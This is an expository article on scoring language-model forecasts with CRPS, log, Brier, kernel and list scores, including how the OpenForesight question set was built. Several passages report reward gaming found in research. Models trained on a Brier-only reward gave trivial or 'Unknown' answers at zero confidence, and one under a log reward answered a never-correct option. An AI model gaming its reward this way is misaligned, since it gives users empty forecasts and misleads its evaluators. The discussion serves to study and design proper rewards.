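Suppose four runs of a model answer 250, 258, 270 and 290 to the question about the vote. Their distances from the outcome, 262, average 13. The differences between answers add up to 264 when each pair is counted in both orders, and dividing by $2 \times 16$ gives 8.25. The CRPS is 13 − 8.25 = 4.75.

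This estimate is too high for a small sample. Four of the 16 pairs compare an answer with itself and have a distance of zero, so the average distance between answers is a quarter too low. The fair version leaves those pairs out by replacing $N^2$ with $N(N-1)$. The second term becomes 264/24 = 11, and the score falls to 2.

The correction matters because the uncorrected estimate rewards overconfidence, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out. Suppose the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model can choose the standard deviation of the bell curve it samples from. The model gets its best expected uncorrected score at a standard deviation of 0.63 with four samples and 0.92 with 25. With the fair version, the best choice is the true value of 1 at every sample size.

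There is still a case for the uncorrected version. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes Google's weather model, keeps it partly because it measures the forecast that users receive, while the fair version measures an imaginary forecast with infinitely many samples. The uncorrected score is right for grading the four numbers a model gave, but the fair version is better for grading the model's underlying distribution, or for comparing a model sampled four times with one sampled a hundred times.

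The fair version also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Separate runs with the same settings and information meet that condition, but a list of twenty possible answers in a single reply doesn't, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

Researchers often choose how many answers to collect based on how much compute sampling takes. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) used 800 samples per task for most methods but only 80 for the method in which the language model writes out whole forecasts directly. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) used 25. *Swift* (Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi, 2025) trained a weather model on the fair CRPS with two samples at a time.

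The log score is much harder to compute from samples than the CRPS, because it needs a density, and getting one means smoothing the samples into a curve. The score then depends on the smoothing. *LLM Flow Processes* fits a bell curve with a minimum width, because a model that repeated the same answer 80 times would otherwise have an infinitely high density there. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the problem for simulated draws in general. It shows that as the number of draws grows, the estimated CRPS approaches the true one under minimal assumptions, whereas the log score needs fairly strict conditions.

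### A forecast that wins under CRPS and loses under the log score

Suppose the answer to a question is 0. One forecast is a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 5.

| Forecast | Average distance from the answer | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
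|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 1, sd 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −11.8 |
| Wide: mean 0, sd 5 | 3.99 | 2.82 | 1.17 | −2.5 |

The narrow forecast scores better on CRPS, but the wide forecast scores better on the log score because it put about 10,000 times as much density on the answer.

Supporters of the log score consider this decisive against CRPS. The narrow forecast gave a probability of about one in 3.5 million to an answer of 0 or less, and the answer was 0. Anyone who had bet on that forecast would have lost nearly everything. Du calls a score "implausible" if a forecast can put arbitrarily many times more probability on the outcome than a rival and still get the worse score. CRPS is implausible in this sense, but the log score is not.

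Supporters of CRPS can reply that the narrow forecast was off by only 1, while the wide one was too wide to be much use, since its central 95% ran from about −10 to 10. Somebody ordering stock or scheduling staff would have done better with the narrow one. CRPS does give credit for being centered on the right answer, since any bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation below 3.8 would have beaten the narrow forecast.

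The example also covers only one outcome, and a proper score rewards honest forecasts only on average. If a forecaster believed the wide curve but submitted the narrow one, their expected CRPS would be 3.96 instead of 2.82. CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence, but much more mildly than the log score, whose expected value would fall from about −3 to about −324.

This mildness follows from a symmetry in CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected penalty for submitting forecast P instead of the true distribution Q equals the penalty for submitting Q when P is true. For bell curves with the same mean, submitting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 is therefore penalized as much as submitting 1 when the truth is 2. Halving every number in the second case halves the penalty, so submitting 0.5 when the truth is 1 is penalized half as much as submitting 2. This explains Du's finding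 that CRPS ranks a forecast that is too narrow by a factor of two above one that is too wide by the same factor.

Whether leniency is a fault depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Bosse and colleagues suggest the log score for forecasts of hospital bed capacity, where excessive confidence could be dangerous. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) takes a similar view of cases where a single misguided forecast could do great harm, but otherwise favors a close relative of CRPS for COVID-19 deaths. Real forecasts of deaths sometimes miss badly, and the log score would need an arbitrary floor to handle those misses. Krüger and colleagues consider the choice "ultimately subjective". That seems right mathematically, but a tournament organizer usually knows something about the users that can guide the choice. Language models often give ranges that are too narrow, and a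 lenient score will hide part of this known weakness.

### When only a threshold matters

CRPS can favor a forecast that is closer to the answer but less useful. A Ukrainian prime minister needs 226 votes, a majority of the 450 seats. To somebody who only wants to know whether Svyrydenko will be confirmed, a forecast of 310 votes is as good as the correct answer, 262, and a forecast of 220 is much worse. CRPS still scores 220 better than 310, because 220 is 42 votes from the answer and 310 is 48 votes away.

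This is a good objection to using plain CRPS for that person, but the remedy is already inside the formula. CRPS is a sum over thresholds, and the user can keep only the ones that matter. If there is just one, what remains is the Brier score on a yes/no question. If there are several, the threshold-weighted CRPS gives each a weight $w(x)$:

$$\int w(x)\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx.$$

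Plain CRPS weights every threshold equally, so it suits a forecast whose many users have different thresholds or whose users are unknown in advance.

If only values above some level matter, you can raise any sample or true answer below that level up to it, then compute CRPS as usual. With a level of 260, the four sampled vote counts become 260, 260, 270 and 290, and the uncorrected score falls from 4.75 to 3.75. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) does this for forecasts of rain from radar, raising every reading below 10 decibels to 10. The readings go down to −32.5 decibels where the radar detects nothing, and differences among readings too low to mean rain dominated the ordinary CRPS.

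*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) shows that a score computed only when the outcome was extreme depends on the shape of the forecast above the threshold, but not on the probability of exceeding it. A forecaster who gave a flood a 1% chance could tie with one who gave it 50%, if both made the same forecast of its depth should it occur.

Weights can change conclusions, so it is important to choose them before seeing the forecasts. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) starts from the user's profit instead. It works out the best decision under each forecast, records what that decision would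 have earned, and looks for a weighted score that agrees with the earnings.

### Other kinds of distance

Nothing in the second form of CRPS requires the answers to be numbers on a line. Replacing $|x - x'|$ with some other distance $h(x, x')$ gives a kernel score:

$$E\,h(X,y) - \tfrac12 E\,h(X,X').$$

This score is half the Brier score when $h$ is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, and it is the RPS when $h$ is the number of steps between bins. The three scores differ only in the distance they assign between two different answers.

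Not every distance will do. Waghmare and Ziegel give the condition: for any answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to zero,

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, h(x_i, x_j) \le 0.$$

The reason is short. If a forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is worse than the honest one by

$$-\tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_j (p_i - q_i)(p_j - q_j)\, h(x_i, x_j).$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the differences $p_i - q_i$ add up to zero. The condition then guarantees that a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

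Ordinary distance between points in space satisfies this condition and gives the energy score, which is used for forecasts of several numbers at once. Squared distance also satisfies it, but the resulting score is not strictly proper. On a line, that score reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, so a forecaster gains nothing from stating the right spread. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains a language model that produces vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Nobody can calculate the likelihood for this model, so the paper uses a strictly proper score that needs only samples.

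### Distance between texts

A kernel score could be used for free-text forecasts if there were a good way to measure the distance between answers. The model could be asked "Who will be confirmed as prime minister?" twenty times, with each reply counting for 5%. The probabilities would always total 100%, and nobody would need to list every possible answer. A kernel score would also give credit for near misses, whereas the score that Chandak and colleagues use treats every answer that doesn't match as equally wrong.

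Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, came close to this. They turned a language model's answers into vectors with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings near each other, and measured how similar the model's answers to the same question were. On CoQA, a set of reading questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this similarity was a better predictor of whether the model was correct than existing methods were. The method also works for closed models because it needs only their answers.

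The experiments, however, tested only the part of the kernel score that measures spread, which doesn't involve the correct answer. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), a thesis on the same approach, judged whether answers were right by how much their wording overlapped with the reference. So the experiments are evidence that distance between texts carries information about a model's uncertainty, but not that it is a fair way to give forecasts credit. The thesis also found that the method did worse without an embedding model, though still better than comparing the wording.

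Embedding distances can mislead because similar texts can describe very different outcomes. Suppose two forecasters each give 60% to the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. One gives the other 40% to Yulia Tymoshenko, a former prime minister, and the other gives it to Denys Shmyhal, the outgoing prime minister. When a forecast has only two answers and gives the right one probability $p$, its kernel score is $(1-p)^2$ times the distance between them. If the embedding model put Tymoshenko at a distance of 0.4 from Svyrydenko and Shmyhal at 0.8, perhaps because of the shared first name, the forecaster who chose Shmyhal would get twice the penalty, even though neither forecaster was closer to the truth. The problem is worse for "The central bank will raise rates" and "The central bank will not raise rates", which differ by one word but are opposites.

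If a language model judges the distances instead, a vague answer can score better than an honest forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that Svyrydenko and Shmyhal each have a 50% chance, and the judge puts them at a distance of 1. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But if the judge accepts "a member of the current government" as a match for both, a forecaster who gives that answer every time gets a perfect score of 0. This happens because the judge's distances break the condition for properness.

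Graded marking doesn't solve the problem either. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) ranks fully correct answers above partially correct ones, and generally ranks partially correct ones above answers that introduce false information. This ranking only compares each answer with the reference, but a kernel score also requires the distance between any two wrong answers.

A safer way is to build the distance from categories that matter to the user. Suppose the question is which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in, and two companies are 0.5 apart if they are in the same industry and 1 apart if they aren't. This distance always meets the condition, because its kernel score is a quarter of the Brier score for the company plus a quarter of the Brier score for the industry. If the answer is Intel, a forecaster who was certain of AMD, another chipmaker, gets a penalty of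 0.5, and one who was certain of Boeing gets 1. Somebody still has to decide whether two answers name the same company, and whether sharing an industry should halve the penalty.

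## Scoring free-text guesses with a stated confidence

The simplest way to score free text is to ask for a single guess and a confidence, then have a judge decide whether the guess matches the answer, without measuring the distance between them. Chandak and colleagues use this method. They want the model to come up with the answer itself because the events most worth forecasting, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are often ones nobody thought to put on a list.

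They also had a practical reason. People write the questions on forecasting platforms by hand, so there are too few to train a model on. Each platform's questions also concentrate on certain subjects, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sports on Kalshi.

### How OpenForesight turns news into questions

Chandak and colleagues built their set of training questions, OpenForesight, from about 248,000 articles that Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times published between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote up to three questions per article, each with some background, resolution criteria and an answer from the article, usually one to three words long. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the questions, picked the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave the answer away.

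| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write questions from the articles | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that the article doesn't clearly settle or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question per article | 157,260 |
| Remove questions that reveal their answer | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

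More than 40% of the questions picked as best contained the answer in their text. When Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without these leaked answers improved the forecasts, and training on 10,000 questions that passed every filter improved them more.

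Every question comes from an article that reports the answer, so the event almost always happened, and the filters don't remove this hint. "Who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025?" would probably not exist if parliament had postponed the vote. A forecaster who knows how the questions are made can ignore the possibility of a postponement, but one who answers the multiple-choice version has to leave some probability for "nobody".

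The test set has 302 questions, which resolved between May and August 2025. Chandak and colleagues selected them from 1,000 questions from five outlets that had supplied no training articles: Al Jazeera, Time, the Independent, Fox News and NDTV. They kept a question only if Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with a search tool, could find the answer. Because newspapers sometimes report events late, they also used the model to find when each answer first became known, and dropped questions whose answers were known before May. They then checked the remaining questions by hand.

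### Why the yes/no Brier score fails

A guess with a stated confidence looks like a forecast on the yes/no question of whether the guess is right. If the confidence is $q$, the Brier score is $(1-q)^2$ when the guess is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that Svyrydenko has a 50% chance of becoming prime minister. Naming her at 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while naming Napoleon at 0% gives a perfect score of 0. If a forecaster honestly states the probability $p$ that an answer is right, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. This is lowest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a forecaster can easily get a perfect score by naming an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it 0%.

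The Brier score is still proper once the forecaster has settled on an answer. But the forecaster also chooses the answer, and so decides which yes/no question is scored. The problem remains even with a fixed list of options. The *WorldReasoner* benchmark applies the Brier score to the chosen option and its stated confidence, so a forecaster who thinks one of the options is impossible can pick it at 0% and expect a perfect score.

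A language model trained only on the Brier score can learn to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that got 63% of the questions right on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They continued its training with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer, and used the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to answer this way, and its accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the reward only to the part of the reply that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%.

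### A score that rewards the likeliest answer

Chandak and colleagues start from the Brier score for several options, which adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. They count the stated confidence $q$ as the probability of the named answer and give every other answer zero. If the named answer is right, the only error is $(1-q)^2$. If it is wrong, the named answer contributes $q^2$ and the true answer, which got zero, contributes 1. They reverse the sign so that higher is better, and add 1:

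$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The score runs from −1 for a wrong answer at 100% confidence to 1 for a right answer at 100%. Any answer at 0% scores 0.

If the named answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p\left(2q-q^2\right) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $q = p$, and the expected score is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the forecaster should also name the answer they think likeliest. Here are the expected scores for a forecaster who gives Svyrydenko 50%, Denys Shmyhal 30% and everybody else 20% between them:

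| Report | Yes/no Brier score (lower is better) | Repaired score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Svyrydenko, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Svyrydenko, 80% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Shmyhal, 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Napoleon, 0% | 0 | 0 |

The repaired score is one point for a right answer minus the yes/no Brier score. Damani and colleagues had already used this formula as a training reward, and they work out when the bonus is large enough to make naming the most likely answer the best choice. If the bonus is $\lambda$ points and a proper scoring rule sets the penalty, this holds when, at every confidence $p$, the penalty for being right exceeds the penalty for being wrong by at most $\lambda$. For the Brier score the difference is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so one point is enough.

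Under the log score, a wrong guess at confidence $p$ scores $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ more than a right one. This difference grows without limit as $p$ falls, so no fixed bonus for right guesses is always enough to offset it. With a bonus of one point, an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a guess known to be wrong, such as Napoleon at 0%, scores 0. The honest guess has the higher expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

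Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the log version did this on nearly every question and got none right, while a model trained with the Brier version got 34.4% right. On HotPotQA, though, the log-trained model didn't collapse in this way and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier-trained one (59.5% against 62.1%). A model trained with the log version therefore won't necessarily learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence, especially if the instructions don't mention that option.

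### Three training rewards

A proper score can still be a poor reward for training. Chandak and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three rewards and compared the results on 207 questions made from Guardian articles. The table shows the average score of an honest guess under each reward.

| Reward | Best stated confidence | Value of a guess with chance $p$ | Value at $p$ = 5% |
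|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | any | $p$ | 0.05 |
| Repaired Brier score only | $p$ | $p^2$ | 0.0025 |
| Sum of the two | $p$ | $p + p^2$ | 0.0525 |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not encourage the model to state an honest confidence, and its average repaired Brier score was below the 0 it would have got by putting 0% on every answer. When the reward was the repaired Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on about 40% of questions. Rewarding the sum of accuracy and the repaired Brier score reduced this to about 4%.

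"Unknown" is not the best answer under any of the three rewards. But under the repaired Brier score, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 more than "Unknown" on average, and it earns less than 0.1 even when it is correct. An advantage that small is easy to miss when the model learns from eight sampled answers per question. Under the sum, the same correct guess earns about 1.1.

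Adding the accuracy reward doesn't make the model misstate its confidence. The expected reward becomes $p + 2pq - q^2$, and because the new term doesn't contain $q$, the slope with respect to $q$ is still $2p - 2q$, which is zero at $q = p$. In the experiment, training on the combined reward led to higher accuracy than training on the repaired Brier score alone, with an equally good Brier score. Chandak and colleagues used the combined reward to train their final model, OpenForecaster, which came close to much larger models. They also added 2,000 yes/no questions to the training because free-text training alone didn't help on yes/no questions.

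*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found a similar gap between theory and training on yes/no questions. Models forecast differently depending on which of five strictly proper scoring rules was used as the training reward.

The size of the accuracy bonus also affects grading. Any bonus of one point or more rewards honesty, but different bonuses can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster answers every question with 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time. Another is certain, and right, on 10% of the questions and says "Unknown" at 0% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. The repaired Brier score slightly favors the second, 0.10 to 0.09, while the sum clearly favors the first, 0.39 to 0.20. A user who wants ideas to investigate would probably prefer the first forecaster, and one who acts only on near-certainties would prefer the second.

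### Naming several answers

A single guess leaves out much of what a forecaster knows. A forecaster who had narrowed the Ukrainian question down to Svyrydenko and Shmyhal would get the same score for "Svyrydenko, 50%" as one who had no idea who else was in the running. Chandak and colleagues concede that assigning zero probability to all other answers is technically incorrect, and that forecasters should ideally report every answer they consider possible.

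Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, had already worked out how to score such reports. A top list names the $k$ likeliest answers, each with a probability. Resin pads the list by dividing the unassigned probability evenly among the answers that aren't on it, then applies an ordinary scoring rule to the completed distribution. Let $m$ be the number of possible answers, $t_i$ the listed probabilities, $u = 1 - \sum t_i$ the unassigned probability and $y$ the true answer. The padded Brier score, where lower is better, is

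$$1 + \sum_i t_i^2 + \frac{u^2}{m-k} - \begin{cases} 2t_y & \text{if } y \text{ is listed}\\[4pt] \dfrac{2u}{m-k} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

This formula needs the number of possible answers, which nobody knows for an open question. But $m$ appears only in denominators, so the terms that contain it shrink to zero as $m$ grows. Reversing the sign and adding 1, as before, leaves

$$\text{list score} = \begin{cases} 2t_y - \sum_i t_i^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is listed}\\[2pt] -\sum_i t_i^2 & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

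When the list has only one answer, the score is $2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues use this score.

Suppose the forecaster with the beliefs above lists Svyrydenko at 50% and Shmyhal at 30%. The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

| Parliament confirms | Svyrydenko only (50%) | Svyrydenko (50%) and Shmyhal (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Svyrydenko | 0.75 | 0.66 |
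| Shmyhal | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| Somebody else | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Expected score | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The expected list score is $\sum p_i^2 - \sum (t_i - p_i)^2$, so honest probabilities maximize it and each honest entry adds $p_i^2$. Adding Shmyhal was worth 0.09, but a third name with a 5% chance would add only 0.0025. Listing unlikely answers honestly therefore raises the expected score only slightly. In Resin's example, five options have chances of 50%, 44%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The expected padded Brier score is 0.688 for a list of one, 0.587 for a list of two and 0.586 for the full distribution.

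The same method fails with the log score, which gives a listed answer $\ln t_y$ and an unlisted one $\ln\frac{u}{m-k}$. With the list above, an unlisted answer scores −8.5 if there are 1,000 possible answers and −15.4 if there are a million, and the score keeps falling as $m$ grows. The effect of $m$ cancels out when we compare two forecasters who both missed the answer. If only one of them missed it, the gap between their scores depends on how many people could in theory have become prime minister of Ukraine, and a large enough number makes this one miss outweigh everything else.

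When there are few possible answers, forecasters can exploit the padding. Suppose four options have chances of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster could list only the first at 50% and the last at 10%. The padding would then split the remaining 40% evenly between the other two, which reproduces the forecaster's beliefs and gives a better expected score than an honest list of the two likeliest options. Resin therefore penalizes any list that gives an answer less probability than the padding gives to each unlisted one. With an unlimited number of possible answers, the padding gives each unlisted one no probability, so this exploit doesn't work.

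In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers, each with a confidence, in a single reply. Their reward is one point for each correct answer minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, the list score differs only in subtracting the sum of the squared errors instead of the average. Under both, a model does best by stating its honest confidence in each answer.

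In practice the model tended not to leave probability unassigned. Puri and colleagues tested it on HotPotQA questions from which they had removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs. Its first answer was right 19% of the time, and one of its three answers was right 27% of the time, so its confidences should have added up to far less than 100%. They tended to add up to 100% even after training, which lowers the list score. If the other two answers were each right 4% of the time, a model that always stated 40%, 30% and 30% would average −0.14, while one that stated the true chances would average +0.04.

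### A bucket for everything else

One remedy is to let the model assign the remaining probability to an extra option. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all the possible answers, plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to one. On open-ended questions, removing only "None of the above" from the instructions raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.10 to 0.13 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.33 to 0.50 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. They graded only the answer with the highest confidence, so the extra option was there to help the model state a sensible confidence in that answer.

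A "none of the above" bucket is easy to exploit if it earns points of its own. Suppose it counts as correct whenever all the forecaster's other answers are wrong. A forecaster who honestly gives Svyrydenko 50%, Shmyhal 30% and the bucket 20% has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. They could instead list only Napoleon at 0%, put 100% in the bucket and always score the maximum of 1. A rule against nonsense names wouldn't help much, because the forecaster could list a few obscure members of parliament.

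An "other" bucket is a problem when forecasters write their own lists, because they decide what it covers by choosing which names to leave out. In that case, it is better to give the unassigned probability neither credit nor penalty, as the list score does. The problem doesn't arise if the question's author defines "other" in advance.

### One confidence for a number

All of these scores assume that an answer is either right or wrong. If a forecaster says "262 votes, 60%", the 60% could be the chance of exactly 262 votes, of 250 to 275, or of anything a reader would call close. If only an exact match counts on a continuous scale, every value has probability zero, so an honest forecaster always reports 0% confidence and scores 0. Chandak and colleagues avoided the problem by removing questions with numeric answers from OpenForesight, which eliminated more than half of the questions remaining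 at that step.

A stated tolerance makes the confidence meaningful, because "within 10 votes of 262" either happens or doesn't, so it has a probability. But the best guess is then the middle of the most probable 20-vote range, which can change with the tolerance. A guess that is 11 votes off also gets no more credit than one that is 200 off.

The benchmark FOReCAst tries to keep a single confidence without a tolerance. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions, of which 349 ask for a quantity and 139 for a date. For these, the model gives one value and the benchmark turns its confidence $C$ into the standard deviation of a bell curve around that value:

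$$\sigma = \sigma_{\max}(1-C) + \sigma_{\min}\,C.$$

If the limits were 1 and 100 votes, a confidence of 60% would mean a standard deviation of 40.6 votes, but a different upper limit would change that figure. Yuan and colleagues calculate the confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its reply, so it isn't really a confidence about the vote. They had tried asking models to state a percentage, but most models gave too few usable numbers or inconsistent ones.

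The benchmark then compares this curve with a second bell curve, centered on the true answer, whose width depends on how much probability density the Metaculus crowd put on that answer just before the question resolved. The penalty works like CRPS, with this second curve in place of the actual outcome. Yuan and colleagues use the crowd because a single outcome doesn't show how uncertain the event was beforehand.

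The result is that a model can lose points for knowing more than the crowd. Suppose the crowd's forecast translates into a standard deviation of 40 votes, and the answer is 262:

| Model's curve | FOReCAst penalty, in votes | Ordinary CRPS, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 262, standard deviation 1 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean 272, standard deviation 40 | 0.7 | 10.3 |

The model that got the number exactly right, and was sure of it, scores much worse than one that was 10 votes off and as unsure as the crowd. Yes/no questions have a similar problem. The benchmark's formula turns the crowd's probability into a target confidence that never exceeds 73%, so a model that is certain and right gets a penalty even if the crowd was also certain and right. The FOReCAst score measures agreement with the crowd as much as forecasting skill. Asking the model for several percentiles would avoid the problem, because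 they describe a distribution that CRPS can compare directly with the outcome.

### Long written forecasts

Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, though someone preparing for a change of government in Kyiv might prefer a page of analysis to a name.

A single confidence for the whole text doesn't work well, because the score would favor forecasters who write less. If a forecast makes ten independent claims that each have a 90% chance of coming true, all ten come true only about 35% of the time. An honest forecaster would expect a repaired Brier score of 0.12 for the whole text, but 0.81 for any one of the claims alone.

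Grading each claim separately has the opposite fault, because the forecaster chooses the claims and can add as many safe ones as they like. The claim that Ukraine will still have a parliament in August, for example, would earn almost a full point. The grader could prevent this by deciding in advance which claims the forecast must address, but that would amount to writing a list of closed questions.

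## Turning open questions into closed ones

Some researchers prefer to write the list of outcomes before anyone forecasts. The forecaster then divides 100% among the listed outcomes, and the ordinary Brier and log scores apply. Nobody has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. Because forecasters no longer choose the answers, they also can't get a perfect score by naming an obviously wrong one, such as Napoleon, and giving it 0%.

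*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with yes/no questions. It is a different benchmark from *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses simulated games. Prediction markets also need closed lists, because traders buy shares that pay out if a particular outcome happens. *Forecast-Dojo* took its 1,568 events and their lists of outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket, so it can compare models with the market. It divides each option's price by the total so that the prices add up to one, then scores the result like any other forecast.

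### Thresholds, bins and "Other"

The simplest way to close a numeric question is to set a threshold. ForecastBench has a template for questions such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The counts come from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, so a program can look up the answer. Karger and colleagues generated 4,207 questions from five such databases, with resolution dates from a week to ten years ahead.

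A threshold question tests only one point of a forecast. Two forecasters who both see a 30% chance that protests rise by at least 10% get the same score, even if one thinks protests might triple and the other rules that out. Asking about more thresholds would separate them, and integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Bins can cover the whole scale with a few options. Metaculus asked how the US climate agency NOAA would rank the global temperature of March 2026. The options were the warmest March on record, 2nd–3rd warmest, 4th–10th warmest, and outside the top 10, and the question resolved as 2nd–3rd. The last bin has no lower limit, so every possible rank falls into exactly one option. Bins can also be much finer. A Metaculus question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month ended up with 152 outcomes, one for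 each count from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher.

When the answer is a name, the usual solution is to list the candidates and add "Other". New candidates can appear after a question opens, so Polymarket also reserves placeholders such as "Person A" (Polymarket, *Negative Risk Markets*). It can later assign a placeholder to a new candidate, which leaves fewer people under "Other". Polymarket therefore advises traders to avoid "Other".

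The changing definition of "Other" also affects scoring. Suppose the list for the Ukrainian question had been Svyrydenko, Shmyhal, "Person A" and "Other", and a forecaster gave "Other" 20%, mainly because of a minister who wasn't on the list. If the platform then assigned "Person A" to that minister and parliament chose them, a program using the final labels would score the forecast as having given the right answer 0%. Using the list as it stood when the forecaster answered would be fairer, because the outcome would then count as "Other".

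Even with a fixed list of answers, scorers still have to match a model's labels to the list. Models in *Forecast-Dojo* have to copy labels such as "Draw (Leeds United FC vs. Manchester City FC)" exactly, and probability on a miscopied label counts as probability on a wrong answer. This can affect the findings. *Forecast-Dojo* reports a correlation of 0.74 between how much new evidence a model noted down and how much its forecasts improved over the course of an event. Ignoring typographical differences between labels lowered the correlation to 0.60.

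### How the choice of bins changes the score

Suppose two people had forecast the March 2026 temperature ranking:

| Rank | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Warmest | 10% | 40% |
| 2nd–3rd | 45% | 40% |
| 4th–10th | 40% | 15% |
| Outside the top 10 | 5% | 5% |

The answer was 2nd–3rd. Here are their log scores if the question had offered different options:

| Options offered | Maria | Tom | Better score |
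|---|---|---|---|
| The four that Metaculus used | −0.80 | −0.92 | Maria |
| Top 3, 4th–10th, outside the top 10 | −0.60 | −0.22 | Tom |
| Warmest on record: yes or no | −0.11 | −0.51 | Maria |
| In the top 10: yes or no | −0.05 | −0.05 | tie |

Maria's and Tom's beliefs don't change from row to row, and reporting them honestly is always their best strategy. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't determine where the question's author should put the boundaries. Tom thought a record was as likely as 2nd or 3rd place, which counts against him only if the list separates the two. A reporter covering temperature records would want that boundary, but someone who only cares whether the month was unusually hot might not.

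Merging options also makes scores look better. A merged option's probability is the sum of its parts' probabilities, so the log score can only rise or stay the same. A forecast that gives $K$ options equal probability has a Brier score of $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.75 for four options and 0.67 for three. A lower Brier score on a question with fewer options may therefore not reflect greater skill.

The options can also influence the forecast itself. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split over the categories a question lists. It suggests that they start with equal probabilities and don't adjust them enough. If Metaculus had split "outside the top 10" into "11th–20th" and "21st or lower", people with this bias would probably have given the two new options more probability together than they gave the single one. *Forecast-Dojo*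 warns models about this and, when the options divide up a numeric range, tells them to choose a central estimate and a spread first, then work out each option's probability from that distribution.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Good closed questions are scarce. *Forecast-Dojo* started with 13,920 Polymarket events for its evaluation period and kept 230, after removing those that were too short, too thinly traded, too predictable or too poorly covered in the news.

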